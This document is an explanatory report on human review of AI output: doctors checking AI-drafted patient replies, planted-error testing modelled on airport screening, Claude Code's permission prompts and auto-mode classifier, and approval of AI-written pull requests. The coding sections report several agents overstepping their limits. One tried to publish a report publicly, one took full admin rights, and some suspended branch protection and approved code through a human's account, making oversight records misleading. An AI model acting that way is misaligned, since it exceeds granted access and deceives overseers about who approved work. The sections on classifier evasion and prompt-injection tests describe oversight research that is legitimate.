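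This experiment also had no group working without AI suggestions, and ten tables are too few to show what happens when reviewers get tired. The finding about typed corrections is still easy to believe, because surveys have long had the same problem. People give fewer "yes" answers once they notice that each one leads to more questions.

### Rejecting should cost no more than accepting

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those the first group flags. The judges then do the same amount of work whether they accept a figure or flag it. At other checkpoints too, rejecting an output should take the reviewer no more work than accepting it.

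A physician can accept an AI-drafted reply to a patient with one click, but has to write a new reply after rejecting one. A clinic could add a button that returns the draft with a short reason and passes the patient's message to a colleague. At the furniture company, the manager could send back a quotation with the note "wrong discount" and leave the salesperson to work out the right one.

Factors outside the software can also discourage reviewers from rejecting drafts. If the company ranks managers by how many quotations they approve in an hour, every rejection hurts their ranking, so it should count a rejected quotation as a completed review. It should also reserve time for corrections, since a colleague who takes over a patient's message has to read it from the beginning. Otherwise, reviewers will know that each rejection adds work for someone who is already busy, and may still be reluctant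 to reject drafts.

If a doctor works alone and has nobody to hand the message to, the software could make accepting the draft a little harder, for example by having the doctor mark the most worrying symptom in the patient's message before sending. This would take a few seconds per message. Neither experiment tested it, and doctors might learn to mark the first symptom they see. But the step would at least direct them to the patient's words, where the evidence of the blood clot was.

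### When a draft takes longer than a blank page

All of this assumes that checking a draft is better than having doctors write their own replies, as they did before AI. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much of an AI draft a doctor would have to change. They collected 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians at a rural health system, used about 144,000 of them to train the models, and ran the tests on sets of 100 to 300 messages.

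For each test message, an automated judge compared the AI draft with a clinician's own reply. It counted how much of the draft the clinician could keep and how much they would have to add. On the set that included the large commercial models, drafts from the best of them were about 20% usable and contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to say. Combining the two measures, Seegmiller and colleagues estimated that the best models would reduce a clinician's edits by 25–26%.

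That result is better than it sounds, because a reply by another clinician would have reduced the edits by only 24%. Doctors disagree about what to tell a patient, so a doctor may heavily edit a draft that contains no mistakes. The tests also used models from 2025, and newer ones have surpassed them. Better models should make fewer medical errors, but doctors will still want to rewrite their drafts unless the models adapt to each doctor's habits.

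Some of the differences were substantive. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% for the clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. Her physician replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

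Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, told Dartmouth that a physician who has to edit 75% of a message may spend more time on it than on writing from scratch. Burdick guessed that the share would have to fall below 30% before drafts brought a substantial benefit. If *w* is the time needed to write a reply, *r* the time needed to read and check the draft, and *e* the share that the doctor rewrites, the draft saves time only if

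r + e × w < w

Suppose that a reply takes four minutes to write from scratch and the doctor rewrites 40% of the AI draft. If the rewriting takes 40% of the usual writing time, it takes 1.6 minutes. A careful two-minute check brings the total to 3.6 minutes, which saves 24 seconds. If the doctor skims the draft in half a minute instead, the saving rises to almost two minutes. A hospital that judges the software by minutes saved will therefore see the best results from the doctors who check drafts least carefully.

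Seegmiller and colleagues did not measure editing time, but others have. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports that clinicians used the available drafts about 20% of the time across more than 55,000 real patient messages. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message but notes that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

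The case for AI drafts is strongest when replies are short and easy to check. Physicians who work with Burdick say that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. A clinic could have AI draft answers about appointments and office policy, and leave messages about new symptoms to the doctor. The blood clot and ketoacidosis cases would both have been left to the doctor. But someone or something has to sort the messages, and a patient can mention chest pain at the end of a request for an appointment.

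AI could also help without writing the reply. Seegmiller and colleagues propose short prompts about what to cover, such as a reminder to ask about pregnancy or to say when the patient should call back. This would keep some of the thoroughness of AI drafts without giving the doctor a finished answer to approve without checking. Nobody has yet shown that it catches more emergencies, and doctors could come to rely on the reminders too.

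### How airports measure detection

Biro's and Beck's experiments each produced a single measurement, but an organisation that relies on human review needs to know its detection rate every month. Airports routinely measure theirs by planting fictitious threats in X-ray images of bags.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, examines four years of records from a European airport, with 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. The software drew on libraries of about 1,000 images and planted one in 2.9% of bags. A screener who spotted a planted image had to examine the bag again without it, and staff searched any other bag that a screener flagged. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that screeners also get a message when they miss a planted image.

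These scores on planted images are useful only if they predict how well screeners spot real weapons. The airport could check this because it also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of 1,184 such tests, and the odds of finding it rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score.

However, screeners found a larger share of the planted images than of the real items, so a screener who spots 90% of planted images should not expect to spot 90% of real threats. The score is better for comparing screeners or months than for estimating how many weapons get through.

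There is less evidence that planting images makes screeners better. The average score at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had simply come to recognise the images. *Aviation Security*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) analysed several months of its own results and concluded that planted images were an effective way to keep screeners vigilant. The TSA also concluded that the results were of little use for designing training. The best evidence of improvement is still the laboratory work by Becker and colleagues, whose participants were students.

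### What it costs, and why staff might object

Scoring one person fairly takes many planted images. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. The last column below shows how many items a reviewer would have to handle if 3% of them contained planted errors.

| Use of the score | Reliability | Planted images per screener | Items at 3% planted |
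|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing groups | 0.7 | 125 | about 4,200 |
| Decisions about individuals, at minimum | 0.8 | 214 | about 7,100 |
| Decisions about individuals, ideally | 0.9 | 481 | about 16,000 |

A doctor who answers 40 messages a day would need about 178 working days to reach the minimum for decisions about individuals. The exact numbers would differ for doctors, because they depend on how much reviewers vary in skill, but a clinic clearly can't judge a doctor on one month of results from planted errors.

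Airports may do something similar when they send screeners with low monthly scores to remedial training, which GAO confirms is the rule in the US. At the European airport, the average screener saw 345 planted images in six months, or about 58 a month. By Buser and colleagues' formula, roughly half of the variation in scores based on 58 images would be due to luck. If US screeners see a similar number, some of them are being sent to remedial training because of bad luck with that month's images.

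A whole team's detection rate is much easier to measure. If 20 doctors each receive five planted errors, the clinic has 100 results, enough to estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points. That would easily distinguish the one-third detection rate in Biro's study from a rate of 90%.

Another objection is that planted items can look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners examine 600 planted images from an airport. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to the objects around it. These images were easier to spot, but the effect was small. Without the poorly aligned images, the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Realistic errors may be easier to plant in text, since an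 organisation can reuse errors its AI system has made.

The organisation also has to count how many sound drafts a reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejects every draft will catch every planted error. Buser and colleagues could not make the equivalent count with the airport's data. The organisation must also keep complete records. GAO found that US airports had failed to submit full results in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software, and that the TSA had not analysed the results nationally.

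Staff may reasonably dislike being tricked by their employer. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew about the monitoring, and an organisation can announce that it plants errors without saying where. Reassuring staff is harder if the score affects their pay, as it does at some airports. Reviewers would then have a reason to warn each other about known fakes and to look for those instead of real faults. Using the results to fix the checkpoint before blaming the reviewer would avoid much of this, and it works well with team scores, which don't identify anyone.

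Planting errors in real work is riskier than showing airport screeners images of fictitious bombs, because a planted wrong dose could reach a patient. The software has to intercept the reply after the doctor presses send, reveal the planted error and bring back the original draft for a proper check. That draft may contain a real error, so the doctor shouldn't relax after finding the planted one. Schwaninger has warned of the same mistake at airports, where screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no planted image.

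A clinic could avoid the danger by inventing the patient as well. A test account would send a message about a swollen, painful leg, and the clinic would see whether the doctor notices that the draft reply overlooks a possible clot. Like the airports' covert tests, this checks the whole process, including how messages are sorted. It works best in a large practice, because a family doctor may notice that the patient doesn't exist. Planting errors also works for other output, including the commands that coding agents ask people to approve.

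## Approving a coding agent's commands and plans

A coding agent is an AI system that changes software by reading files, editing them and running commands. If a developer asks it to fix a failing test, the agent opens the relevant files, changes a few lines, runs the test and tries again if the test still fails. Most of these steps are harmless, but the agent can also delete a folder, overwrite a colleague's work or upload a password to a public website.

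One safeguard is to make the agent ask for approval before acting. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Manual mode in which it can read files freely but needs approval for most actions that edit a file, run a command or use the network, according to the documentation page *Choose a permission mode*.

A coding agent's approval prompt is about as well placed as a checkpoint can be. The developer sees the command just before it runs, so nothing can be added after the approval, as happens when a partner adds two cases to a brief after the cite-check. The prompt is a hard gate because the command can't run until the developer answers. Refusing takes one keystroke, the same as approving, although it may leave the developer with a stalled task.

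The review scope is weaker because the developer has to answer yes or no and work out alone what to look for. For example, the command `git reset --hard` throws away any changes the developer hasn't saved to the project's history. That may be what the developer wants, or it may destroy a day's work, and the command looks the same in both cases.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

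Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported 93%.

These rates look careless, but they don't prove carelessness. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them.

Anthropic measured the detection rate by planting errors in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

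The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). An automated classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to block an action, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the rest of the table is calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
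| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The bottom rows show that combining the two checks would have added little. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Using both checks would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have required asking people about every command.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop could have another cause. People who click through quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, and Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap.

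### A company testing its own product

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing the prompts as the default with auto mode, which uses the classifier. It has a commercial interest in longer uninterrupted runs, and it reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more code changes. Independent researchers haven't repeated the study, but the sample is large, so chance would move the testers' 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way.

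A bigger problem is that the testers worked in an environment built for the study. They had no code of their own to lose, and they couldn't recognise from a folder's name that it held a colleague's only copy of something. Developers on real projects may well check commands more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than someone working alone late in the day. Even if real developers caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would catch only 41% of them.

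The classifier's 89% also warrants caution because the study used clearly dangerous commands. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 actions, taken from its employees' sessions, that went beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17%, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In a later pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

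In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A user answering the approval prompt has an advantage here because they know what they meant.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. In March, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which means about four unnecessary interruptions for every 1,000 such actions a developer's agent takes.

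The study therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that people who answer a stream of prompts while trying to get something else done miss most of the obvious dangers. It doesn't measure how well a specialist examines a single command before it changes a live system. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was arguably a step backward for anyone who carefully checks every action.

### What the flagged sessions add

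Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

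Both figures are shares of flagged sessions, so neither is the chance that an ordinary session causes serious damage. The comparison also depends on how often each kind of session gets flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. If it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto sessions, about six manual sessions and seven auto sessions would involve serious damage, making auto mode slightly worse. For auto mode to be worse, its sessions would have to be flagged more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. There is no particular reason to think they are, but the published figures can't rule it out.

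Developers also choose their mode, and some switch to manual approval when they work on live systems, where an agent has more opportunity to do serious damage. Manual sessions could then contain more harm even if the approval prompts worked well. Auto sessions, however, may run longer and include more actions, which would make a lower rate of harm in them more impressive.

A randomized trial could settle most of this. Anthropic could randomly assign new accounts a default mode and count serious harms per 10,000 sessions, including sessions that nobody flagged.

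### Why plans meet more resistance

Claude Code users can also review the agent's plan before it starts work. In plan mode, the agent reads files, explores the project and writes a proposal without editing the source code. The user can then approve the plan and let the agent proceed, approve it but check each edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change.

Users reject 39% of plans, thirteen times the rate for individual commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, which is plausible because a plan is written in ordinary language, arrives at a natural pause and concerns things developers care about, such as which part of the program to rewrite. A developer who spends three seconds on each of 100 prompts hardly thinks about any of them, yet uses five minutes in total, which is enough time to read a plan properly.

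But a developer may reject a sound plan because they prefer another software library or notice that the request left something out. The third option on the menu covers any request for a change, however small. Nobody knows what share of the plans were faulty or how many faulty ones users approved, so neither the 39% nor the 3% figure measures how often users catch faults. Anthropic could measure this by planting a bad step in a plan, such as deleting a backup before testing its replacement, and counting how many users object.

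An experiment published in October suggests that people may give an agent's larger choices less independent thought than the 39% implies. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to examine data with a coding agent and make a policy recommendation. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* reports that they were advising a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme. At four points, each analyst had to choose between two defensible methods. A coin flip determined which method the agent favoured, and the agent made the best honest case for it.

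The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, when 50% would have meant it had no influence. Analysts who started with the opposite view changed it in 60% of cases. Afterward, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their decisions, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the experiment can't show how many bad plans experts would approve. It covered only one task, and the agents were set up to take a side. Herdagdelen and colleagues also work at or with Anthropic, although this result doesn't reflect well on its product. Still, the experiment shows that a thoughtful conversation about a large decision can end with the expert choosing the option the agent favored. A simple precaution would be to have the agent present two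 plans with the case for each and no recommendation, though the experiment didn't test this.

Even a perfect plan review would miss some dangers, because the agent chooses many of its actions after the review. Anthropic describes how its own agent tried to upload a report to an internal drive, failed, and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The plan would have said something like "share the report". In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. A classifier stopped both actions, but a reviewer could have approved a sensible plan in each case without learning about the dangerous step.

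Fewer, larger checkpoints are therefore good for settling what the agent should do, and the rejection rates suggest that people engage with them. But they can't replace checks on individual actions. In Claude Code, approving a plan can even remove those checks. If the developer started the session with the option to bypass permissions, one of the possible responses to a plan approves it and turns off further prompts.

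### A gate with an off switch

The testers had to answer every prompt, but ordinary users can write rules that allow some types of command without asking. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one. Many of these rules cover any command that runs Python code, which is close to allowing everything, since Python code can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

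More than 60% of users had at some point skipped permission checks altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Some of these users were probably working in an isolated container, where a bad command can't reach anything valuable. Anthropic's documentation recommends bypassing checks only in such containers, but users can ignore that recommendation.

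A hard gate is optional in practice if the reviewer can remove it. Engineers at the software company Gusto were moving toward bypassing permissions because they were tired of the prompts.

The formula from the beginning shows what this does to protection. If a quarter of sessions skip the prompts and the remaining users are as attentive as the testers, the checkpoint stops

c × d = 0.75 × 0.136 ≈ 10%

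of dangerous commands, assuming that they occur equally often in both kinds of session. Forcing the completion rate back to 100% would add less than four percentage points. The extra prompts might also lower the detection rate, given how the testers did after their fiftieth.

Companies also can't solve this by asking people to read more. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

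### Sorting actions before asking

The alternative is to ask for approval of fewer actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* proposes sorting actions by reversibility and potential damage. The table applies this to coding, with examples from Claude Code's rules and from companies that use it.

| Treatment | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Let it run | Reading a file, editing a file inside the project | Reading changes nothing, and version control can restore an earlier version of an edited file |
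| Refuse it | Sending source code or passwords to an outside site | Nobody can take back a leak |
| Ask a person | Changing a live system, emailing a colleague | The action may be right, but it affects others and depends on what the developer wants |

The engineer Kai Zhou built a system like this at Nuro, a self-driving technology company. A small AI model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person through Slack, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

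Auto mode handles the third row differently. Reading and ordinary edits inside the project go ahead, but the classifier, rather than a person, judges most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. If the check fails to return a verdict, Claude Code refuses the action instead of running it unreviewed, according to Anthropic's documentation.

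Sorting can help even when it makes mistakes. Let *s* be the share of dangerous actions that the system sends to a person, and *d* the share of those that the person refuses. The arrangement stops *s* × *d* of them. When the agent asks about everything, *s* is 1 and, if developers resemble the testers, *d* is 0.136. A system that passes on only 80% of the dangerous actions does better if

d > 0.136 ÷ 0.8 = 0.17

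The testers reached roughly that level early in their sessions. So a developer who sees fewer than fifty prompts might already make up for a sorting system that misses one dangerous action in five. Detection may improve further if the experiments on rare targets carry over to commands, because a larger share of the remaining prompts deserve a refusal. Any actions the system refuses outright would add to these gains.

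The sorting has to be based on what a command does, because its name may not show this. An agent can write a harmless-looking script and then run it with Python, so auto mode ignores rules that allow every Python command, and Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge the contents of a script the agent has written. *A Two-Dimensional Framework* warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones make the sorting system hard to maintain.

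Another way to reduce prompts is to limit what commands can reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a sandbox in which the user lists the files and internet domains that commands may touch, and the operating system enforces the limits. The news site Forkast reports that this cut prompts by 84%. Enforcing the limits doesn't require guessing what anyone intended, but someone must configure the sandbox for each new task, and it provides no way to judge whether an email to a colleague is a good idea.

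People may also lose skill when they see fewer commands. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that long use of automated systems wears down the abilities that oversight depends on. A developer who hasn't judged a routine command for six months may be worse at judging the rare dangerous one. That worry is reasonable, but the testers had plenty of practice within each session and did worse at the end.

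### What developers of agents do now

Auto mode became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, and in late October Anthropic announced that it would extend the mode to most of its Claude apps. According to the current documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations with a configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Automated runs with no user present also start in Manual mode, and in those runs Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged for it in advance.

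OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to compare how well the two products resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material. None of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's models with permission checks bypassed, so the classifier had very few attacks to stop. The difference came mostly from the underlying models, so the test offers little guidance on when to involve a person. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

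Others keep a person involved for selected actions. According to OpenAI's system card for Operator, an agent that uses websites, the user must confirm before it takes actions with real-world effects and actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, and it refuses some high-risk tasks. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers choose which actions a person must approve, edit or reject. Microsoft has told the US standards agency NIST that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

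### Where a person should still look

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It also warns in its documentation against using auto mode to replace review of sensitive operations. Some of its customers also keep human review for sensitive actions, although Vorwerck's examples come from companies that Anthropic chose to feature. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, checks every action by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure or sends data to live services. Zhou reads the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the healthcare company Garner Health, doesn't let auto mode approve Slack messages or emails.

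The company's own testers missed six in every seven dangerous commands, but this advice still makes sense if the review differs from clicking through prompts. Kunsman decides in advance that a piece of work is dangerous, works in sessions of about twenty minutes and expects to answer for the result. Nobody has measured how many dangerous commands reviewers catch under these conditions, but this approach avoids the long run of harmless prompts that preceded the testers' worst results.

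Developers shouldn't have to remember to switch modes. Claude Code lets them write a rule that always requires their approval for a particular type of action, even when they have bypassed the other checks. A team could write such a rule to cover every command that changes its live database. The rule would also apply when the classifier wrongly treats a vague request as permission.

The prompt could be more useful. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* criticizes guidelines that tell users to audit and double-check an agent's work when the tools for doing so hardly exist. Anthropic already provides some of the missing information to its classifier. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the classifier is given the current state of the project, and before the agent sends code anywhere, Claude Code checks whether the destination is public or private. A prompt for a person could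 include the same facts, such as "This will discard changes to 14 files" or "This destination is public". Anthropic could repeat its tester study with prompts like these to see how many more people say no.

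## Releasing AI-written code: approval by a second person before production

Most commands that a coding agent runs affect only one developer's copy of a program. The team has another chance to catch mistakes before the agent's code reaches customers. The developer or the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to add changes to the shared version of the program, usually called the main branch. Automated tests run, a colleague reads the changed lines (the diff), and someone merges the pull request into main. Deployment then puts the new version on the servers or devices that customers use.

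A faulty line in main can hold up colleagues, but it can't overcharge a customer until it is deployed. On some teams, a merge triggers deployment automatically, so any review has to happen before the merge. Manji (2026) explains in *Who Approved This?* that the London startup Bashi AI keeps a separate production branch, and any code merged into it goes live. A team like that needs a checkpoint on the production branch even if it already has one on main.

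### How the gate works

Teams that host their code on GitHub can configure it to enforce this review. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the settings, which work roughly as follows.

1. An administrator protects the main branch and sets how many approvals a pull request needs. The team can also name code owners, who must approve any change to the files they are responsible for.
2. A developer opens a pull request. GitHub refuses to merge it until the approvals are in and the required tests have passed. Authors can't supply the approval for their own pull requests.
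3. If a reviewer requests changes, the merge stays blocked until the reviewer approves or someone with the right permissions dismisses the objection.
4. If anyone changes the diff after an approval, GitHub cancels the approval and the reviewer has to look again.
5. Someone merges the pull request or adds it to a merge queue, which reruns the tests on the change together with the others ahead of it.

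Cancelling old approvals after a new commit is optional, and it creates extra work. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals in under three weeks, affecting a quarter of the pull requests. In 29 cases, the new commit had only brought the branch up to date with main. One engineer said that approving an unchanged diff again took almost no effort. That is reasonable, but it can also get reviewers used to approving without reading.

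By default, the rules don't apply to administrators, so a team has to switch on a separate option to include them. Even then, an administrator can turn the protection off, merge a change and turn it back on. In the weeks before Bashi AI's gate became stable, agents using an administrator's account had suspended the rules to merge individual changes. Manji points out that the settings page shows only the current settings, and recommends logging every change to them, including who made it and why.

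Some overrides are legitimate. If customers can't pay and the only available engineer has a fix, waiting for a colleague to wake up may do more harm than merging it. The engineer should record the reason and have someone review the change the next morning, so that an auditor can tell the override apart from a change nobody approved.

### An approval doesn't show that anyone read the code

When a reviewer approves a pull request, GitHub records the account, the version of the code, the decision and the time. The record doesn't show whether the reviewer read the diff, and it may not show whether the reviewer was a person.

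Manji, the technical lead at Bashi AI, directed many coding agents that worked through the lead's own GitHub account. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 pull requests into main, excluding routine updates by a bot. All 263 had passed the required test and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But in 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from an agent using the lead's account. For 57 of the 71, there were also signs that an agent had worked on the change itself, though on GitHub these looked like one colleague approving another's work.

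Manji made the decision for some of the 71 approvals and an agent passed it on, so not all of those changes went unread. An agent decided the rest, and Manji kept no record of which were which. The remaining 192 merges had approvals from the two engineers' accounts, but one of the engineers also used agents to read the diff, run the tests and draft the review, then checked their findings before posting. Counting approvals would give a completion rate of 100% but wouldn't show how many changes a person had examined.

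Some approvals also came with conditions that the gate did not enforce. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a figure that could be wrong. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. If the engineer had requested changes instead, GitHub would have blocked both merges.

Teams can also openly let an AI system approve code. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), administrators have been able since September to count its AI reviewer's approval toward the required number. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. This is more honest than having an agent approve code through a colleague's account, but when the option is on, a rule requiring one approval no longer guarantees that a person was involved.

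Manji proposes giving agents their own accounts, listing only people as code owners, and requiring a code owner's approval. Agents could then comment and merge, but their approvals wouldn't satisfy the requirement. They also shouldn't have permission to change the approval settings. Bashi AI hadn't yet tried this arrangement. It would establish that a person had made the decision, though not how carefully they had read the code.

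### What Amazon did or didn't require

In early March 2026, some customers of Amazon's website and app couldn't check out or see prices. *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by Ars Technica on 10 March, described a meeting about a series of outages. The meeting's briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a "trend of incidents".

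The newspaper also reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said in an email that Amazon would use the meeting partly to introduce new safeguards (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). One of them would require more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also called the meeting routine. Fortune (2026) reported that the Financial Times had seen two versions of the briefing document and that the reference to AI-assisted changes had been removed before the meeting.

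The email and the denial could both be accurate if Amazon planned the rule and then dropped it, but Amazon didn't say that in its statement. Several later accounts still present the rule as fact, including The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. It isn't clear that Amazon ever required senior approval, so the company isn't a reliable example of such a rule working or failing.

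Amazon's account of the cause is a little strained, since it says that the cause was unrelated to AI but also that the engineer was acting on bad advice from an AI tool. If no AI wrote the code, a rule that applied only to AI-written code would not have covered the incident. A rule for AI-assisted changes would have covered it only if the engineer had mentioned the advice. The certificates for AI-generated court filings have the same weakness. The same remedy works here, which is to decide who must review a change based on what it could damage, regardless of who or what wrote it.

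### How people review AI-written changes

Public projects on GitHub record every comment and approval, so researchers can study code review on a scale that is impossible for legal briefs. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16% of all the pull requests.

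These figures look much less alarming next to those for human-written changes to the same projects. Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people. The middle row below adds together two of their categories.

| In the same projects | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| At least one human reviewer | 30% | 31% |
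| Human comments that gave instructions to an AI agent | 26% | 2% |

People were about equally likely to review either kind of change. But a quarter of their comments on an agent's work were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a formatting error, rather than assessments of the code. The records don't include anyone who read a diff carefully and merged it without writing anything.

In Agarwal, Miller and colleagues' *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' merged pull requests that had no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to near the human-written rate of about 14% by early 2026. However, for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked for it. The equivalent figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

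When a checkpoint requires a second person, the developer who assigned the work to the agent should count as its author, not as a reviewer. They chose the task and wrote the instructions, so they will probably share any misunderstanding in them. Whether they count as author or reviewer also determines whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's. For its own coding agent, GitHub doesn't count the approval of the person who requested the work.

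In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for approval fatigue by comparing each reviewer's earlier reviews of agent pull requests with their later ones. The data covered 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79.

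Reviewer fatigue could produce that pattern, but so could better code. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good agents would have kept commenting as much. This isn't very convincing, because a reviewer who finds fewer problems has less to write. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same months, which is better evidence that the pattern was specific to agents. That comparison still can't distinguish reviewer fatigue from improvements in the agents.

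The time records also don't show whether reviewers are rubber-stamping code. The typical delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes the time a pull request spent waiting for someone to open it. Other studies have mixed findings. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code, which suggests they weren't rubber-stamping it.

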